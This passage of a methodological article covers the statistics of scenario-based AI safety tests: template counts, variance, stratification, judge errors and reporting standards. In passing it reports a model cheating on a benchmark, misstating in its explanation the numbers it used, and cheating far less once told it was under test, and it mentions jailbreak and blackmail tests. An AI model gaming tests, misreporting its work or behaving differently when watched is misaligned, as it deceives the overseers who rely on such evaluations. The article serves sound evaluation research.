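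An evaluator can use a small pilot to choose between designs. In Messing's simulations, the D study always identified the most useful single change when the data followed the assumed model. But a pilot can only inform choices about the facets it varied, so an evaluator who pilots a single template can't predict the benefit of writing more.

### Why near-copies do not count

The easiest way to turn the original eight templates into 40 scenarios is to change the names, but this only produces variants of the same eight templates. Suppose the evaluators make five versions of each template and run every version 50 times. If they treat the 40 failure rates as independent, they will report a standard error of about 2.7 points. The true standard error is 5.3 points, slightly worse than in the original test, because there are still only eight templates and now only 40 variants instead of 200.

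Tools that generate scenarios make this mistake easy. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the documentation for one such tool, describes how to turn five scenarios with two variations each into 15 evaluations. One of the standard variations, called "noise", changes only a small detail such as the user's name or a tool's name. With the invented test's template variance of 0.020, five templates give a standard error of at least √(0.020/5), or 6.3 points, however many variations the tool adds.

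Near-copies still help reduce the influence of wording. For this reason, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used 12 scenario instructions that suited a coding agent and added a rephrased version of each, which made 24 tests but only 12 templates. Some benchmarks report both numbers. For example, *ClashBench* lists MobileSafetyBench, a test of agents that operate phones, as having 250 tasks from 110 underlying scenarios.

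Evaluators can run a few versions of each scenario to check whether new versions should count as separate templates. Versions can count separately if their failure rates differ as much as those of unrelated scenarios, as in the three company email environments that Järviniemi and colleagues built.

### Ways to produce varied templates

Survey designers divide a population into strata and sample each one separately. Yansaneh, in *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys*, recommends making units within a stratum as alike as possible and the strata as different as possible. This improves precision and guarantees that important groups are represented. Yansaneh adds that stratification helps most at the first stage of sampling. In a safety test, that stage is the choice of templates. An evaluator could define strata by industry, tools, type of harm and what the model stands to gain,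 then decide how many templates each stratum gets before writing any.

In the invented test, the evaluators could put templates 7 and 8, which contain threats to replace the model, in one stratum and the other six templates in another. If they knew that a quarter of the scenarios of interest contain such threats, the difference between the strata's average failure rates (31% and 3%) would no longer count as sampling error. The standard error would fall from 5.0 to about 2.6 points, the same as 38 templates would give without stratification. The 2.6-point estimate is optimistic because the strata were chosen after seeing the results and one of them has only two templates.

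Writing templates to a plan doesn't remove their author's habits. Suppose the average failure rates of different authors' templates vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. A failure rate estimated from forty templates by one author would then have a standard error of 4.6 points, instead of the 2.3 it would have if authors didn't differ. If eight authors wrote five templates each, the standard error would be 2.7. The authors should work separately, since a team that shares first drafts may end up with variations on one idea.

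Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recruits authors in this way. It added 70 seed instructions, which are short descriptions that one model uses to build a scenario for another, and invited outsiders to contribute more. It advises authors to brainstorm widely, draw on real incidents and conversations with colleagues, and discard ideas that seem redundant. Anthropic ran each target model once on all 181 seeds with each of two auditor models, which conduct the test, for a total of 362 transcripts per target. If the seeds varied as much as the invented templates, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, with less than a fifth of the invented test's trials.

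Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, and calls that number "largely arbitrary". A small standard error is of limited use when the average is taken over an arbitrary mix of seeds. Evaluators can address this by weighting strata of seeds to match deployment. Comparisons between models are less affected, as *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) also notes.

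Language models can now write whole test suites. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present a tool that generates scenarios for a behaviour the user describes, runs them and scores the results. They produced a suite of 100 tests for each of four behaviours in a few days. Such tools can lower the cost of a template from the bottom row of the cost table towards the top, provided the scenarios really differ.

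Bloom has a diversity setting for this purpose. At 0.2, a suite of 50 tests consists of ten scenarios and small alterations of them. With the invented components, that suite would have a standard error of 5.8 points, compared with 4.2 for 50 distinct scenarios. Gupta and colleagues found that a judge model rated suites as more diverse when the setting was higher. But scenarios that look different to a judge can still produce the same behavior in the tested model, so failure rates are a better check than the judge's ratings.

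They also compared repeated runs of a scenario with altered versions of it. In both cases, scores varied little if the scenario almost always or almost never brought out the behaviour, and varied most in between. One would expect this similarity if altering a scenario has little more effect than running it again.

The choice of models to write the scenarios and play them out also matters. For a suite about political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Another test compared a model instructed to become ever more peppy with an ordinary model. The gap between their scores was about 6 points for most of the models that played out the scenarios, but only 1 point for GPT-5. When Gupta and colleagues generated suites three times with the same settings, the failure rates were usually similar, but the same model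 had written all three versions. An evaluator who uses generated scenarios should therefore have several models write them and several play them out.

People also need to review what the models write. *PropensityBench* used human reviewers to check every generated scenario. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* reports that annotators reviewed ten scenarios from each of 16 risk categories and found problems in 13 of the 160, most often an unclear role or task or a wrong risk label. Such reviews find faulty scenarios, but finding repeated ones requires comparing scenarios with one another.

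### When more runs are the right purchase

More runs are useful when the claim covers only the existing templates, for example when a developer wants to know whether a fix worked on eight known problems. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, recommend giving each question a number of runs proportional to the standard deviation of its results. Under this rule, template 8 in the invented test would get about 620 of the 2,000 trials, and the three templates without failures would get none. The standard error for these eight templates would fall from 0.60 to 0.44 points, but the standard error for scenarios in general would stay at 5.0 points.

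This rule is risky when failures are rare. Evaluators have to estimate the standard deviations from a first batch of runs, and a template with a 1% failure rate has an 82% chance of showing no failures in its first 20 runs. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so it would get no more runs and the evaluators would miss its failures.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also divides a fixed budget between tasks and repeat runs, and uses disagreement between runs to set the width of the interval. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, its intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 cases. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

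Repeat runs are also necessary for a verdict on each scenario. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses to each prompt from a small Llama model. A single response matched the majority verdict of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three matched it for 95%. The agreement is somewhat higher because the three were among the 20. Developers need this accuracy if they plan to fix failures in particular scenarios, but it isn't necessary for estimating an overall rate.

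A pilot also needs at least two runs of each variant, so that the G study can separate differences between variants from chance.

Sometimes another template is too expensive. If each template cost as much as 2,000 trials, the original design would cost as much as 18,000 trials, and adding a ninth template would use up that whole budget, leaving none for trials. The evaluators should then keep their eight templates and spend the rest on runs.

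In many tests, though, evaluators could cut runs and lose little. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing an item once its estimate is precise or stable enough, and stops less readily when success rates are close to zero. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten runs of each, it removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. A 57% saving on the invented test would free 1,140 trials. If writing a template uses as much of the budget as 50 trials, that would cover 18 new templates with 13 trials on each.

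## What a report should state

With the invented test's variance components, 2,000 trials give a standard error of 5.1 points if they come from eight templates and 2.3 points if they come from 40. Someone who reads only that the model failed in 10% of 2,000 trials can't tell whether the test used eight templates or 40.

### The invented test written up twice

Many evaluators would report the invented test in one sentence:

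> The model took unsafe actions in 10% of 2,000 trials (95% confidence interval: 8.7% to 11.3%).

A full account needs a few more details, which are also invented:

> The test estimates how often the model misbehaves in office work when misbehaving would help it reach its goal. Two authors drafted 12 templates and dropped four because the model never failed in 20 pilot runs of each. They made 25 variants of each remaining template and ran the model ten times on every variant. The results exclude all pilot runs. The model failed in 200 of 2,000 runs, or 10%. The failures per template, out of 250 runs each, were 0, 0, 0, 5, 15, 25, 55 and 100. The 95% interval is 8.2% to 11.8% for these eight templates, and 0% to 22% for the wider set of templates the authors might have written and kept. A beta-binomial model gives 4% to 30% for the wider set. The variance components are 0.020 for templates,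 0.010 for variants and 0.060 for runs. Without template 8, the failure rate is 5.7%. One judge model scored every run. People checked random samples of 100 runs it marked as failures and 300 it marked as passes, and found six false alarms and three missed failures. Extrapolated to all runs, these errors would change the failure rate to 10.3%.

Everything in the longer version except the check on the judge comes from records the evaluators already have. The longer version's interval for the eight templates is slightly wider than the usual one because it accounts for the similarity between runs of the same variant.

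### A minimum list

| Item | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| The population the claim covers | It determines whether templates are fixed or random, and so which interval applies |
| Numbers of templates, variants and runs | The same total can come from very different designs |
| How the authors wrote, selected and discarded templates | Selection can bias the rate, and no interval allows for that |
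| Failures and trials for each template | Readers can check the average and see how much the rates differ |
| The unit of analysis | A rate per prompt and a rate per response can differ several-fold |
| The intraclass correlation or variance components | Other evaluators need them to plan tests and interpret clean results |
| One interval for these templates and one for the wider population | The second can be ten times as wide |
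| The result with each template left out | One scenario may account for most of the failures |
| The judge's false alarms and missed failures | Both change the measured rate |

The number of failures in each template is the most useful item to report, because readers can use it to calculate the spread, a t interval and the leave-one-out results. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) likewise argues that agentic benchmarks should produce diagnostic results and not only an average.

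Reports should also give both intervals when they compare models. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If evaluators published only the narrower intervals, readers could easily conclude that one model was better in general.

### Discarded templates

In the full account, the evaluators dropped four templates because the model never failed on them. Counting these as 0% would lower the average from 10% to 80/12 ≈ 6.7%. If the claim covers situations like those four, 10% is probably too high. Dropping templates because their tools didn't work would be much less worrying, since that reason doesn't depend on how the model behaved.

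*Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators who refine a test in stages to record what they changed, why, and how the results changed. The guidance mainly covers capability tests, but such a record would be even more useful for safety templates that their authors tuned until a model failed.

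### Leaving out one template at a time

If *x̄* is the average over *k* templates, leaving out a template with failure rate *x*ₜ changes the average by

$$\frac{\bar x-x_t}{k-1}.$$

For template 8, this is (10 − 40)/7 ≈ −4.3 points.

| Template left out (invented test) | Its failure rate | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 2% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 6% | 10.6% |
| 6 | 10% | 10.0% |
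| 7 | 22% | 8.3% |
| 8 | 40% | 5.7% |

The range from 5.7% to 11.4% isn't a confidence interval. Any two of these averages share six of their seven templates, so they differ much less than the results of separate tests would. The jackknife, a method for calculating standard errors from leave-one-out results, corrects for this overlap. It adds up the squared differences between the eight averages and 10%, multiplies the sum by 7/8 and takes the square root. The result is a standard error of 5.0 points, the same as the one calculated from the spread of the template rates.

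Evaluators should also recompute the average with related templates left out together. For example, the average is 3% without templates 7 and 8, which both contain a threat to replace the model.

When comparing models, the evaluators can apply the same check to the difference between them. Model B fails 5 points more often than model A, and the gap stays between 4.3 and 5.4 points whichever template they leave out. Model C also fails 5 points more often than A, but without template 1 the two models have the same average failure rate.

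The independent tester peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of cheating and reported the results in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The model cheated in about 10% of runs on average, but nearly all the cheating came from two environments. Without those two, the average would be close to zero. If the environments have equal weight, there can be at most about 20 of them, because with more than 20, even a 100% rate in two would give an average below 10%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often overall, but readers would need its rate in each environment to tell how general that difference is.

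### Errors by the judge

In the full account, people confirmed 94 of the 100 failures they checked, so about 188 of the 200 recorded failures are probably real. They also found failures in 1% of the passes they checked, which suggests about 18 missed failures among the 1,800 passes. The corrected failure rate is (188 + 18)/2,000 = 10.3%.

The two kinds of error nearly cancel here, but the number of missed failures is uncertain. The 95% interval for three in 300 is about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 4 to 52 missed failures. Evaluators should also state which template each error came from. If all three missed failures came from template 2, for example, its recorded failure rate of 0% would be doubtful.

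Human reviewers make mistakes too. When graders flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, peralice skimmed them and at first suspected bugs in the graders, because the model's account of its solutions seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. Reviewers need to check what the model did, not just its explanation.

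### Current practice

In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials for a yes/no measure of harm. None of the documents gave the correlation between trials.

In the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to at least one harmful response, but not how many harmful responses there were in total. Each prompt could have up to five, so the rate per response was between 4/1,640 and 20/1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Anthropic noted that about half of the responses were harmful in one of the four cases, but that doesn't determine the total. Reporting the number of harmful responses would have removed the ambiguity. The invented test has the same ambiguity, since the model failed in 10% of trials but at least once on five of the eight templates, or 62.5%.

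OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers more of the list. It gives refusal rates with 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). OpenAI explains that attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and warns that the earlier models' rates don't represent real traffic. Part of Astra's advantage over those models may come from the prompts having been written to defeat them.

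Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This is a good way to check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks. But the text beside the results doesn't state whether the intervals account for similarity between prompts from the same attacker. If OpenAI calculated them as though the prompts were independent, they cover only the variation expected across more prompts from these attackers, and a new attacker could do considerably better or worse.

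Another of OpenAI's tests has a much clearer population. The company simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Because the tasks come from real use, they are better evidence about OpenAI's internal coding work than hand-written scenarios would be, though they are weaker evidence about use in hospitals or banks. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and clarified which alignment tests it had built after training.

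The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes most safety results in words. For instance, it describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's "but within the margin of error". That margin could refer to new runs of the same prompts or to new prompts, and a few words in the summary could make clear which.

Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a measure of how often the model recognises a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic clearly defines a score of 6 or more as meaning that the model's internal state was connected to a concrete choice. But cheema found the results incomplete and saw little or no estimate of how much this recognition changed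 the model's behaviour.

peralice measured such an effect directly by adding a sentence to one environment's prompt that identified it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The published chart has 95% intervals, but with one environment they can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

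### Kaur's table and the NIST draft

Kaur proposes a reporting table with 22 fields, which evaluators would fill in for each model and type of harm after a test with no failures. The US government's NIST has also drafted guidance, NIST AI 800-2, which it announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, inviting comments until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's practices for analysis and reporting in detail.

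| Subject | Kaur's table | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The strongest claim that the design supports | Qualified claims |
| Counts | Exact failures, trials and responses per prompt | Trials per test item, as a setting to choose |
| Sources of variation | Intraclass correlation and effective sample size | Randomness in outputs and the choice of test items |
| Results for each item | No field | Evaluators should consider reporting them |
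| Transcripts | No field | Releasing them is an emerging practice |
| Differences in wording | Consistency across rewordings | A warning that the analysis may not account for prompt format |

Kaur's table is stricter about counts and dependence, and the draft is better on results for each item. An evaluator could combine them, but would have to group trials by template when calculating the effective sample size, as Kaur's own discussion of template families implies. The table uses *m* for the number of responses per prompt and uses the same *m* in the design effect. In the invented test, each variant is a separate prompt with ten runs, and runs of the same variant have a correlation of 0.33. The formula would give a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.33 ≈ 4 and an effective sample size of about 500, although the right number for new templates is about 35.

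The table also includes fields that need new experiments, such as how often the test detects a model known to be unsafe. These experiments would make a clean result much more informative, but evaluators who can't run them can still report everything on the minimum list.

Researchers at Princeton University want the final guidance to add the variance between runs of each task, worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures. Severity is particularly relevant to safety tests because they may count both drafting a threatening email and sending it as failures.

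NIST does not appear to have finalised the draft by early December 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the initial version. In November, NIST opened comments until February on another draft, described in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Official guidance is also an imperfect fit for scenario-based safety tests. The 800-2 draft concentrates on capabilities, though it notes that many of its practices apply to other properties. The network's document excludes both tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and the interpretation of results. Evaluators who test for blackmail or sabotage therefore have to adapt advice written mostly for other purposes.

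### Publishing results without publishing templates

Evaluators may reasonably object that publishing details spoils the test, because templates can end up in the training data of later models. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios similar to their tests, failure rates on those tests fell without a matching improvement elsewhere. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. NIST has launched a testing programme that hides its data from models before testing, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

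Evaluators can report almost everything on the minimum list without publishing the text of any template. The full account of the invented test gives eight failure rates without describing any plot, and readers can still use them to calculate an interval for new templates. Evaluators can also label the templates with letters and keep the same letters in later reports, so that readers can follow changes on each one. Keeping the templates secret from the public doesn't stop a developer that tests its own model from training on them.

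Transcripts are harder to release safely because they usually contain the whole scenario. An evaluator could publish transcripts only from templates it no longer plans to use.

Readers can use anonymous rates to check the statistics but not the templates. They can't tell whether templates C and D are near-copies, or whether either resembles the work they want a model to do. Broad labels for the industry, the tools and the type of harm would help them judge how relevant the templates are to that work, while revealing little about the templates' content. An outside evaluator could check for near-copies by reading the templates in confidence and reporting how many are really distinct. Kaur goes further and proposes that independent bodies keep the test sets under controlled access.
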